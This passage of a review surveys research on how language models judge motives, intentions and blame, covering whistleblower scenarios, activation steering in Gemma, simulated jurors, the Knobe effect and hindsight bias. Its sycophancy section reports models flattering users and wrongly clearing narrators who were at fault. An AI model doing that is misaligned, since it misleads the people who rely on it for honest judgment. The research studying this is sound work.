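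People named a hostile motive, such as revenge or embarrassing the colleagues, in 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers, depending on the version. Gemma named one in 0% to 1%. When the researchers inserted a sentence giving Stephan a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55% and 93%. With a sentence of similar length about moving an armchair in his apartment, it was between 0% and 7%. Gemma readily attributes malice when the story includes a reason for it, but seems less likely than people to do so when the story doesn't.

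The comparison with people is not quite even, because the researchers cut Gemma's answers after the first sentence, which left less room for a second motive. Some of the other results were also unstable. Adding the armchair sentence raised the share of answers naming duty from 35% to 72% when Stephan told the compliance department, but lowered it from 35% to 9% when he told the authorities. The free-text figures for duty are therefore poor evidence of the motives Gemma attributes to Stephan. The hostility result is much more reliable, since the armchair sentence barely affected it and the grudge changed it greatly.

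### Changing the internal state

A probe can find information in a model that the model doesn't use, so Wu and Shi altered Gemma's activations directly, which is called steering. They took the average activations for the hostile everyday texts, subtracted those for the dutiful texts, and added a multiple of the difference while Gemma was answering about Dr Bauer. With a multiple of 0.88, the average hostility rating reached the human level, and the average self-interest rating came within 0.06 points of the human one. Steering towards self-interest with a multiple of 0.92 had much the same effect on both ratings. The ratings seem to depend on the internal states that separate these motives.

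The rating for duty was harder to correct. It hardly moved until the multiple reached 0.8, then fell steeply. It matched the human rating at a multiple of 0.90, but by then the rating for concern had dropped to 0.81 points below the human one.

The steering was also less precise than the matching averages suggest. Getting Gemma to attribute more hostility raised its rating for concern from 0.53 to 0.78 points too high. Shifting the activations along the hostility probe's own weights didn't work, so the pattern that best detects hostility is evidently not the one that best controls it. Small shifts barely changed the rating, and large ones left the model unable to answer with a digit.

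Wu and Shi conclude that the two biases need different remedies. Developers could correct inflated ratings of virtue at the output, for instance by calibrating them against human data, but that would not help with hostility that the model never detected. However, Wu and Shi steered only the motive ratings and did not test whether steering would also lower Gemma's rating of Dr Bauer's character.

### The physician who stays silent

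Wu and Shi's results for the silent physician don't fit their suggestion that models may be charitable by default. Gemma rated him lower than people did on all four motives, including duty (by 0.37 points) and concern for others (by 0.85). The five models in the earlier study differed from one another in how they rated him, and the table gives their average ratings alongside those of the smaller human group.

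| Judge | Duty | Concern for others | Self-interest | Hostility | Character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.37 | 3.24 | 3.80 | 2.06 | 2.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.98 | 3.10 | 3.05 | 1.38 | 3.46 |
| GPT-4o | 2.26 | 2.27 | 2.73 | 1.61 | 2.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.01 | 2.96 | 4.78 | 1.06 | 1.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.88 | 3.77 | 2.14 | 1.55 | 4.09 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.74 | 1.75 | 4.64 | 1.84 | 2.19 |

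Compared with people, DeepSeek and Llama attributed his silence more to duty and rated him more favorably, while Gemini and gpt-oss attributed it more to self-interest and rated him less favorably. Low hostility ratings were the only result common to all of them.

One explanation is that many models infer motives from how good the act looks. Reporting fraud looks admirable, so they attribute admirable motives to someone who reports it but not to someone who ignores it. If so, a model might be uncharitable to someone whose act looks bad, including someone who caused harm by accident. A general reluctance to suspect malice would instead make the model more charitable to that person. The Dr Bauer case can't distinguish between these explanations, because he harms nobody by accident in any version.

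Wu and Shi also collected ratings from four newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. For the physician who does report, all four saw more concern for others than people did, and less self-interest and hostility, although some of the differences were small. Together with Gemma and the five earlier models, that makes ten models with this pattern. The internal readings come from Gemma alone, and outsiders can't repeat them on a model whose developer keeps its weights private. A comparison with Gemma's base model, which might have shown whether later training produces the charitable judgments, was inconclusive.

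### Evidence from other scenarios

Both stories about Dr Bauer and Stephan involve whistleblowing, so they can't show how models read motives in general. Research on other situations addresses parts of the question. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models how much responsibility and blame people bore for bad outcomes. The cases included traffic accidents, food allergies, military strikes and disputes from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. On a four-level scale, the best model, Grok-4.3, matched the rating of two psychology experts 58% of the time.

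The researchers trained probes on five smaller open models to detect whether a character had acted deliberately, then steered the activations towards or away from that reading. In all five models, at certain middle and later layers, steering towards deliberateness tended to raise ratings of responsibility and blame, and steering away tended to lower them. This connects a model's reading of someone's state of mind to its verdict, which the research on Dr Bauer did not do.

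In that work, however, "intention" means only that the person performed the act on purpose. A soldier who fires on a building under orders acts with intention in this sense, whether he hates the people inside or dreads hurting them. The results therefore can't show whether models interpret motives charitably.

Another comparison suggests that, outside whistleblowing too, models can reach the same verdicts as people for different reasons. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave 500 short moral problems to people and models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority human verdict 88% to 89% of the time. When people and models judged an everyday act wrong, they also chose which of ten principles applied, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises. The researchers measured the overlap between two judges by dividing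 the number of principles both chose by the number at least one chose.

Machidon and colleagues asked which principles an act violated, not what the agent wanted. Average overlap was 0.42 between two people, 0.35 between a person and a model, and 0.69 between two of the three leading models. The leading models therefore resembled one another much more than people did. People overlapped only modestly less with models than with each other, and the 0.35 includes four weaker models.

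The human ratings also don't establish what motivates whistleblowers. *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) describes mixed evidence on whether moral concerns are their main motive. If a model attributes less hostility to whistleblowers than people do, the model could be underestimating it or people could be overestimating it. A hospital that used Gemma to screen complaints about staff would need to know how often employees report one another out of spite, which ratings of a fictional physician don't measure.

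## What happens when people state their intentions

Models had to guess why Dr Bauer reported the fraud, but in real disputes people usually explain themselves. When Grace tells the police that she thought the powder was sugar, her answer can affect a judge in three ways. If the judge trusts her, it provides information about what she believed. The way she gives it can also matter, because the judge may see tears as remorse or a changed story as evasion. Finally, her answer puts pressure on the judge, because continuing to blame Grace now means calling her a liar, which is awkward if she is the one asking for the verdict.

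A model that judges her more leniently after she states her intentions may be responding to any of these. Only a response to the information would show that the model treats what people say about their intentions as true.

### Self-justification and self-blame

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested how easily a narrator can sway a model's judgment. It used 2,939 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each dilemma in 11 ways that were meant to leave the conflict itself intact. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then gave 129,156 verdicts, each of which could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information.

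| Edit | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial change | A remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| Narrator blames self | "I feel like I messed up here" | 10.5% |
| Others blame narrator | "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 11.6% |
| Narrator admits a habit | "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" | 12.1% |
| Narrator denies wrongdoing | "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | 11.0% |
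| Others support narrator | "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 9.1% |
| Other party has a habit | "They've done this kind of thing before" | 10.6% |
| First person, without forum language | "Am I at fault?" | 21.3% |
| Third person | "The main person" | 27.3% |

Depending on the model, 4% to 13% of verdicts varied when the researchers asked the same question again, so the trivial changes had no detectable effect. The six added sentences changed only slightly more verdicts. But when a sentence counted against the narrator, 76% of the verdicts that switched between clearing and blaming the narrator went from clearing to blaming. Reporting other people's disapproval had the largest effect, at 4.3 percentage points.

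Denying wrongdoing raised the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator alone by 1.9 percentage points. In one post, a man's girlfriend asks him for Earl Grey tea, although caffeine often gives her severe anxiety. He asks whether she is sure, and she feels judged. Three of the four models originally blamed nobody. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of asking whether he was in the wrong, three of the four blamed him, and Claude called him "paternalistic".

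Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious. Their evidence that models distrust self-defence is weaker than their evidence that models trust self-criticism. Across the three edits that favoured the narrator, 60% of the verdicts that switched between blame and no blame moved towards blame, but the share was also 60% after changes of presentation that favoured nobody. The edits that added denials also replaced anything in the post that contradicted them. One such edit deleted "I felt bad for blowing up", so the model may have reacted to the missing regret.

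The sentences also contain little about intention. "I don't think I did anything wrong" is the narrator's judgment of their own conduct, and a judge can ignore it without doubting the narrator's account of the facts. "I was trying to spare her an anxiety attack" would state an intention, but the man had already made his concern clear in every version. The experiment is therefore more a test of whether a model defers to the narrator's opinion of the case than of whether it believes the narrator's stated motive.

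Retelling the story in the third person comes closer to that question, because it turns the narrator's claims into apparent facts. If a model discounts people's accounts of themselves, its verdicts on the main person should become more lenient. If it favors whoever is speaking, they should become harsher. Neither pattern was clear. Verdicts moved from blaming one party towards blaming both or neither. The researchers had also replaced the forum's labels with plainer ones for these versions, so the new wording may explain part of the change.

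### Defendants and simulated jurors

A criminal trial separates the defendant's words from the other evidence more cleanly than a forum post does. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) used this separation to build the JuryBench benchmark. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 contestable criminal cases with two alternative defendants each, and a practising lawyer checked them. Twenty models played 12 jurors whose politics ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Each juror chose between acquittal and a list of charges, with and without a statement of about 15 sentences from the defendant. The models made 432,000 decisions in total.

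An expert scored the severity of every charge from 0, for not guilty, to 15. The effect of a statement is then:

statement effect = severity without the statement − severity with the statement

If a juror would have convicted a defendant of a crime scored 10 but settles on one scored 7 after the statement, the effect is 3. A negative effect means the statement made the verdict worse for the defendant.

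When people stated their intentions, verdicts stayed the same in 68% to 86% of decisions, depending on the model. The statements made the average verdict harsher in 15 of the 20 models. The average changes were small, ranging from +0.55 for Gemini 3 Flash to −0.59 for Qwen3, with a mean of −0.11 across the models. Some individual changes are presumably random, because models in the forum experiment sometimes changed their verdicts on an unaltered post.

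People reacted much as the models did on average. Wu gave 25 of the cases to 12 Americans without legal training, and their average statement effect was −0.29. On the same cases, the models averaged −0.34, although individual models ranged from +0.50 to −0.92. The participants kept their verdict 70% of the time. They gave the two verdicts one after the other, which may have encouraged them to stick to the first, and 12 people are too few to represent the public. Still, the comparison gives no sign that models in general are more easily persuaded by defendants than people are.

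It is harder to tell what the jurors were responding to. In one case, a woman's partner has died of a stab wound after a fight in her apartment. She tells the jury that he had threatened her for weeks and came at her with a bottle, that she was terrified, that she didn't plan to kill him and that she is sorry. The jurors get new facts, a stated intention, fear and remorse all at once. She also in effect admits that she stabbed him. Because that is no longer in doubt, a juror might believe everything she says about her intention and still convict her of a more serious crime than before.

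The lawyer had rated how emotional and remorseful each statement was, and Wu estimated how these ratings related to the statement effect. More emotion was associated with greater leniency in a modest majority of the models, and more remorse in a sizeable minority. For half of the models, remorse made no clear difference. A match between the juror's politics and the defendant's background mattered more consistently than either. One simulated juror, for example, found a defendant's fear for her baby credible "as a mother". The analysis doesn't include a measure of the defendant's claimed intention, so we can't tell how much that claim contributed to the effect.

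### Remorse as a signal

Remorse is easier to isolate in shorter texts. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) had GPT-5.1 add an emotion to one-sentence descriptions of contested acts from the same Reddit forum. In one, the narrator buys a purebred puppy instead of adopting from a shelter while "feeling remorse". Seven models rated how morally acceptable each act was, from 1 to 7. Negative emotions such as anger and disgust generally lowered the ratings, but remorse raised them. Relief, a positive emotion, lowered them, perhaps because it suggests that the narrator had expected trouble.

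The added remorse changes neither the act nor the buyer's goal, so the higher rating is a response to the remorse itself. Averaged over all six negative emotions, however, ratings fell by 1.15 points in Qwen-3-8B, but only by 0.24 in GPT-5.1 and 0.17 in Gemini 3 Flash.

Four people also rated 100 of the situations, and the negative emotions raised their ratings by 0.25 points on average. Saim and Jiang take this as evidence that models respond to emotion in a way that people do not. With so few raters, one of whom gave much higher ratings in the negative versions, the comparison is too weak to show how people in general respond.

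Remorse helped the puppy buyer but had mixed effects in JuryBench, probably because different things were in dispute. Nobody doubts that the narrator bought the puppy, so regret can only reflect well on the buyer. In court, regret can settle whether the defendant committed the act. Several simulated jurors gave reasons like "Though feeling regretful, he did admit". The 12 human participants apparently reasoned the same way, since their verdicts were also harsher when statements were more remorseful. On the forum, "I feel like I messed up here" similarly disadvantages the narrator, because it answers the question the model has to decide.

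### Discounting self-interested speakers

A person accused of something has an obvious reason to claim good intentions, and a model has to notice that reason and discount the claim accordingly to judge it well. The closest tests concern advice. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, described someone recommending a financial product, a property or a medical treatment, and varied how close the speaker was to the listener and how much the speaker stood to gain.

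The researchers compared the models' reactions with those of an ideal listener. This listener assumes that a speaker chooses what to say by weighing two rewards:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for someone purely selfish to 1 for someone purely altruistic. The listener works backwards from the recommendation to judge the product's quality. A selfish speaker who earns a large commission would have recommended the product whether or not it was good, so the recommendation carries little information. The same recommendation from a devoted friend who earns no commission carries much more. The same reasoning applies to excuses. Grace would say "I thought it was sugar" if it were true, but she might also say it if it were false, to avoid prison.

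In these short scenarios, four large general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave less weight to advice when the adviser stood to gain from it, much as people do. Their ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.92 to 0.94 and with the ideal listener's at 0.79 to 0.91. Three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, matched the ideal listener less closely, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.72. DeepSeek-R1 did well when it received the advice itself but did not respond sensibly to motives when it was helping a user who had received it.

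The models did much worse with 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. Their ratings of the products hardly depended on how much they trusted the channel or thought it gained from the deal, and correlations with the ideal listener stayed below 0.2. Reminding the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations to 0.31 at most. These low correlations don't mean that the models believed the adverts. Correlations were generally lower for longer messages, which suggests that other details distracted the models.

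*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) points to a similar gap between having an ability and using it. It reports that Claude Opus 4.5 detected invented statistics every time they appeared on their own. But when one participant in a group discussion cited them, they moved the model's estimate as much as valid statistics did.

Some models also lean towards believing a text when asked directly whether it is deceptive. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), GPT-4o-mini and three smaller open models tended to label statements truthful when given a simple prompt. When asked to reason step by step, some of the smaller models instead tended to label too many statements deceptive.

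Most of these models are now old, and none of the tests involved an excuse for harmful conduct. A model might therefore discount an accused person's claims either more or less than a YouTube channel's. Still, the results suggest that a model that discounts a self-serving claim in a short, tidy story may not do so when the claim is buried in a long one.

### Siding with the user

Research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users excessively, suggests that models are too easy on people who describe their own conduct. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied how models protect a user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. Their benchmark, ELEPHANT, includes 2,000 posts from r/AmItheAsshole in which the top comment blamed the narrator and 2,000 in which it did not. On average, eight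 models cleared the narrator in 42% of the cases where the top comment had assigned blame, with a range of 18% to 65%.

In one post, visitors to a park can't find a bin and leave their bags of rubbish hanging on a branch. The top comment blames them, because visitors are expected to take their rubbish home from parks without bins. GPT-4o judged them not at fault and added, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable". The visitors had not explicitly stated that intention, but GPT-4o inferred it from their search for a bin and gave it more weight than what they did. A model that favours good intentions would be expected to respond this way, but so would one that tends to say nice things to users.

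The error rates show some bias towards the narrator, though not in every model. When limited to a one-word verdict, GPT-4o cleared 52% of the narrators that the top comment had blamed and blamed only 5% of those that the comment had cleared. Gemini 1.5 Flash made the opposite error more often, clearing 18% of the blamed narrators and blaming 47% of the cleared ones. Asking GPT-4o for direct advice, even if critical, reduced its rate of wrongly clearing narrators from 52% to 41% and raised its rate of wrongly blaming them from 5% to 10%. That request adds nothing about the narrator's intentions, so at least this part of the leniency must depend on what the model infers the user wants.

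*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) used a stricter test with 1,000 pairs of posts, each pair presenting the same conflict from both sides. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that her mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks about the same evening. The model has to say whether the person asking is in the wrong, and clearing both people would be inconsistent. The study compared the programming interfaces developers use with the chat websites the public uses.

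| Model | Cleared both sides, developer interface | Cleared both sides, public chat website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Three of the four models were much more likely to clear both sides when used through their public website. Chat websites often add instructions to a model, for example to be warm and supportive, but Klem and Peters could not identify the cause of the difference or explain with any certainty why DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern.

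A model that clears both sides isn't always flattering them. The models could answer only that the person asking was or was not in the wrong, with no option to say that neither the girl nor her mother was to blame. The two versions also differ in content, since the mother's calls the evening "much-needed", which gives her a sympathetic motive that the daughter's version lacks. A model may clear the mother because of that motive, because it tends to avoid criticizing the person it is talking to, or both.

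### How both findings can be right

Models side with narrators too often, yet a narrator's self-defence doesn't seem to make a favourable verdict more likely, and a defendant's statement more often hurts than helps. These results are compatible because research on sycophancy measures how often a model clears the narrator at all, while JuryBench and the tests that add sentences to forum posts measure how much a verdict changes when someone says more. For example, a model might wrongly clear 42 of 100 narrators, and 40 of the same 100 after each adds "I did nothing wrong". It would be too lenient both times, even though the denial barely changed how many narrators it cleared.

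The speaker's role also differs. In JuryBench, the model judges a defendant whose case file exists independently of anything the defendant says. A forum poster often appears to the model as the user, and has chosen every fact in the story. A model that accepted this account would favour the narrator even without a plea of innocence. But one-sided information can't be the whole explanation, because the forum's commenters read the same posts and still blamed the narrators.

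How the verdict is requested may matter even more. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied only how they asked for a verdict on 1,200 of their stories. On unedited posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system message, where developers put a model's standing instructions, changed 22.5%. When the researchers dropped the instructions and sent only the post, as an ordinary user might, 55% changed. Reasoning models were not noticeably more stable, changing 19.4% of their verdicts across the different ways of asking.

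The changes mostly favoured the narrator. The models put the narrator alone at fault in 38.2% of cases when choosing from a list of verdicts, but in only 9.2% when giving free advice. Some of the difference comes from answers that gave no verdict, which made up 21% of the free responses to unedited posts. The model that sorted the responses used this category more often than human raters did, so the real drop in blame may be smaller. But among free responses that reversed the narrator's standing, 775 cleared a narrator blamed in the verdict chosen from the list, and only 100 did the opposite.

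The same four models can therefore look strict or indulgent depending on whether someone asks them for a ruling or just tells them a story. ELEPHANT complicates this explanation, because the models it tested wrongly cleared the narrator in 44% of cases when they had to give a one-word verdict and in 40% when they answered freely. Cheng and colleagues counted a free-form answer as blaming the narrator if it acknowledged any wrongdoing, even in one mild criticism within a sympathetic reply, so these answers look stricter in the results than they would feel to the person receiving them.

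## How outcomes change a model's verdict

To study how outcomes affect a model's verdict, researchers keep a person's conduct the same and change its result. If the verdict is harsher after a bad result, the model may have inferred that the person meant the harm or should have foreseen it. It may also have blamed the person for the result itself, without changing its assessment of what they wanted or could have known.

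These possibilities can distort measurements of the intention share. Suppose a story doesn't say what Grace believed about the powder, and a model infers from her friend's death that she knew it was poison. Its verdict will seem to depend on her intention, even though the death changed it.

### The chairman and the environment

In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead, and the environment suffers. Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". Of those who read about harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of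 those who read about help said he had helped it intentionally. The tendency to call a foreseen side effect intentional when it is bad is known as the Knobe effect.

The two chairmen differ in more than the result, because one ignored a warning and the other ignored good news. A reader may reasonably think worse of the first man's state of mind, so the effect need not be a mistake. Many researchers regard it as a bias in how people apply the idea of intentional action, but Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) note in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* that Knobe has argued otherwise. Because both chairmen know what will happen, the story can't show whether a model would see intention in a harm that nobody expected, such as an accidental poisoning.

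*Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) was one of the first attempts to repeat Knobe's experiment with a language model. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu gave GPT-3.5 the materials of 14 psychology experiments, about 1,000 times each. They could not analyze the results of six, including Knobe's, because the answers hardly varied. They call this the "correct answer" effect, since the model treated questions on which people disagree as if each had one right answer.

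Almeida and colleagues had more success with four models of the next generation, collecting 100 answers to Knobe's story from each. As in the human experiment, the models first rated how much blame or praise the chairman deserved and then said whether he had acted intentionally. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 always called the harm intentional and never the help. Llama 2 also showed the effect, but some of its answers were the opposite. The blame and praise ratings also varied little. Claude 2.1, for example, gave the helpful chairman 3 for praise in every run, on a scale from 0 to 6.

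### Why identical answers exaggerate an effect

The gap between harm and help was 59 percentage points in people and 100 in the three models, but the two figures measure different things. The human percentage is the share of people who hold a view. A model's percentage comes from asking the same system repeatedly, so it mostly reflects how strongly that system prefers one answer to the other.

When a model chooses between "yes" and "no", it gives each answer a score and then picks at random, with odds that depend on the scores:

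chance of "yes" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−g/T))

g is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose a model with T = 1 has a g of 1.5 for the harmful chairman and −1.2 for the helpful one. It answers "yes" 82% of the time for harm and 23% for help, just like Knobe's participants. If the temperature is cut to a third, the model answers "yes" 99% of the time for harm and 3% for help. The gap grows from 59 points to 96, although the model's scores for the chairman haven't changed. Training that makes a model more decisive could have the same effect at an ordinary temperature. Almeida and colleagues had set GPT-4 to answer more randomly than usual, and its answers still never varied.

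A model's near-unanimous answers can also depend on the order of the options. When Park and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about its politics, it selected "conservative" in 99.6% of runs, but "liberal" in 99.3% when they reversed the options. Most of the uniform answers they rechecked did not change this way.

Cohen's d can be misleading when researchers use it to report effects on rating scales, because it grows as the spread of the ratings shrinks. If a bad outcome raises the average blame rating by one point for both people and a model, but the model's ratings have half the standard deviation, the model's d is twice as large.

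### Later replications of the Knobe effect

Graded ratings avoid some of the problems with yes-or-no answers. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), people rated the harmful side effect 7.62 for intentionality on average and the helpful one 4.47. Fine-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama and Mistral also rated the harmful side effect as more intentional. The gap was largest for Gemma, and all three fine-tuned models showed a larger gap than their base models.

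*HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models on 12 classic experiments. These included Knobe's chairman story and a second story of his about a lieutenant and his soldiers, in which 77% of people called the harm intentional and 30% called the help intentional. One measure is the probability that the human and model answers support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists. It averaged a poor 0.464 across the four social psychology experiments. That average is weak evidence about the Knobe effect in particular, because the other three experiments concern first impressions, favouritism between groups and students' beliefs about campus drinking.

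Across the benchmark, simulated participants tended either to reproduce a human effect closely or to miss it almost entirely, and the effects they showed tended to be more extreme than in people. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model produces the answer of the participant it predicts, while a real sample contains people who disagree. The "correct answer" effect therefore seems to persist in models newer than GPT-3.5. Giving each simulated participant an age, a gender and an education improved agreement with people for nine of the ten models, though the best score overall was only 0.53.

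Knobe's story is famous, but recall of the published finding is unlikely to explain much of how the models answered. The models recognized most of the 12 experiments, yet rewording the tasks and removing identifying details changed the agreement scores by at most 5.2 percentage points.

Fine-tuned models call a bad side effect intentional more readily than a good one. It is much less certain how the size of this difference compares with that in people, because most of the evidence that it is larger comes from models that gave the same answer every time.

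### Hindsight in models

A bad outcome can also make a harm look more foreseeable, and so make the person look careless. Almeida and colleagues tested this by repeating two of Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments. In both, someone takes a risk, as Ms. Russel does with the flood, and the story ends either harmlessly or in disaster.

In one experiment, the models estimated the risk in a story before reading one of two endings. They then answered six questions, about the probability of the harm, the person's reasons for not expecting it, recklessness, negligence, blame and punishment. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 gave harsher answers to all six when the story ended badly, even though their earlier estimate was still in the conversation. The effects ranged from 1.43 to 5.97 in Cohen's d, while the largest effect among people was 0.83. Gemini Pro changed only its two judgments of how likely the harm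 had been, but it gave just 28 usable answers.

Part of this again comes from the narrow spread of the models' ratings, which varied about half as much as people's on average. That would roughly double the effect sizes but would not usually make them several times larger, so these models probably did respond more strongly to the outcome than people did. Raising an estimate of risk after a disaster can be rational, because a flood is some evidence that floods were likely. But negligence depends on what the person could have known beforehand, which the flood doesn't change.

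Newer models may not share the problem. In late 2026, Jhang tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at two levels of reasoning effort) on 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes (*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*). A model might read, for example, that a man knocks on his neighbour's door, and estimate how likely the neighbour is to invite him in. In one condition, the model predicted the outcome. In another, it first learned what had happened, then had to ignore that and predict from the situation alone.

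After learning the outcome, these models gave slightly lower estimates, by at least 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points depending on the model and setting, whereas hindsight bias would have raised them. The models may have overcorrected, but Jhang doesn't identify a cause and notes that the wording of the question or earlier exposure to these public test items could have contributed. Without the instruction to set the outcome aside, the estimates were 3.9 points higher in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.9 points higher in Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort. By comparison, learning about the drowning in the bath story raised people's estimates by 12 points.

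Jhang's experiment involves no harm or blame, so a model that shows no hindsight bias about a knock on the door might still judge that the mother should have expected a drowning. Jhang also cites a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues in which learning the outcome shifted models' comparisons of clinical timelines toward hindsight bias. The large effects from 2023 no longer describe current models, but the newer results don't yet show that those models judge accidents without hindsight bias.

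### Negligence and common practice

How much hindsight matters depends on how a judge decides what counts as careless. One approach, common in law and economics, weighs the cost of a precaution against the risk. The Hand formula, after the American judge Learned Hand, says that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose flood protection would cost Ms. Russel $20,000 and would prevent a loss of $1 million. If the chance of a flood is 1%, the expected loss is $10,000 and she may spend the money on kitchens. If it is 5%, the expected loss is $50,000 and she is negligent. A judge whom the flood has persuaded that the chance was 5% all along will therefore reach the opposite verdict.

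People can judge whether someone was careless by asking what others do, or by weighing the cost of a precaution against the protection it gives. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) tested which standard language models follow by repeating an experiment by the legal scholar Christopher Jaeger. Jaeger's participants read about four accidents that the person responsible could have prevented with some precaution. He varied whether 90% or 10% of people take that precaution, and whether it is cheap or expensive for the protection it gives. Arbel had seven models judge the same accidents while playing 99 invented people. Each accident had a new conversation so that no answer could influence the next.

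| Change in the story | Rise in negligence, people | Rise in negligence, models |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of people take the precaution, not 10% | 4.98 points | 9.71 points |
| The precaution is cheap for what it prevents | 1.1 points (not significant) | 4.41 points |

Both people and models gave more weight to common practice than to cost. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that put cost first. Courts have long treated common practice as evidence of reasonable care, not as its definition. Arbel argues that a model reciting legal doctrine would not have produced this ranking, so the models must have learned something about how ordinary people think.

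The models again responded more strongly than people did, about twice as strongly to common practice and about four times as strongly to cost. Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what matters to people than at judging how much it matters. The stronger response to cost might come from legal texts in the models' training data. It is also possible that people do care somewhat about cost and that Jaeger's sample of 99 was too small to show it.

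Relying on common practice could limit hindsight bias, because a flood doesn't change how many farmers had bought flood protection, even though it may change a judge's idea of how likely floods are. However, Arbel's stories all ended in accidents, so the experiment can't show whether a bad ending has less effect on a model that relies on common practice.

### Outcome bias when negligence stays the same

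Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the same decision more harshly after a bad result than after a good one. It can occur even when a judge thinks two people were equally careless. To distinguish it from hindsight bias, a researcher has to check that the outcome hasn't changed the judge's view of the risk or of the person's care.

In the second experiment that Almeida and colleagues repeated, the models read two endings to the same story, one of them bad, and judged the person in each. GPT-4 put the probability of the harm at 50% for both endings in all 99 usable runs, and its ratings of recklessness and negligence didn't differ significantly between them. Yet it very consistently assigned more blame and punishment when the story ended badly. Kneer and Skoczeń's participants showed much the same pattern when they saw both endings. The outcome only slightly affected their other judgments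 but clearly raised blame and punishment. GPT-4 was thus subject to moral luck, as people are, so this result doesn't support the idea that outcomes affect models' judgments less than people's.

Claude 2.1 behaved less like people. The table gives the outcome's effect on its answers in Cohen's d.

| Question | One ending read | Both endings read |
|---|---|---|
| Weak reasons to expect no harm | 5.97 | 1.76 |
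| Recklessness | 5.21 | 1.92 |
| Negligence | 5.77 | 1.73 |
| Blame | 4.47 | 6.37 |
| Punishment | 2.86 | 5.62 |

When Claude saw both endings, the outcome affected its judgments of carelessness much less, as happens with people, but affected its judgments of blame and punishment more. For Llama 2, the outcome's effect increased on every question except the one about the person's reasons. Gemini Pro showed no significant effect on any question, but it gave only 27 usable answers, which may have been too few to detect one.

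One explanation is that these models took the comparison as a hint. Arbel warns that a model shown two cases side by side may infer that the experimenter expects different answers and give them, or may make its answers match to appear consistent. People face both pressures too, but they seem to respond mostly to the pressure to be consistent. If Claude and Llama gave different answers because they inferred that these were expected, their results with both endings would reflect how they interpret questionnaires more than how they judge people. The same doubt applies to GPT-4, although if it had varied its answers for this reason, it would presumably have done so for negligence as well.

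All four models date from 2023, and the stories kept the person's intention fixed. The results show that outcomes could directly affect the blame that models of that time assigned, but not how large this effect was compared with that of intention.

### Responsibility without penalties

Outcomes affect people's judgments most when they are deciding on punishment, so a model that is reluctant to penalize anyone may look indifferent to outcomes. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) shows how far this reluctance can go in decisions about medical care. It describes two patients who need the same kidney. Patient A has no harmful habits, while Patient B has drunk heavily, smoked, taken drugs or eaten badly, which may have contributed to the illness. The researchers asked 12 models questions from an earlier human study, and tested seven of the models both with and without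 extended reasoning.

Asked whether Patient B was responsible for the habit, people averaged 4.42 on a five-point scale and the models 4.43. In a related version of the story, the participants also had to say who should get the kidney:

| Judge | Gave the kidney to Patient A |
|---|---|
| People | 67.6% |
| Models without extended reasoning | 24.7% |
| Models with extended reasoning | 9.4% |

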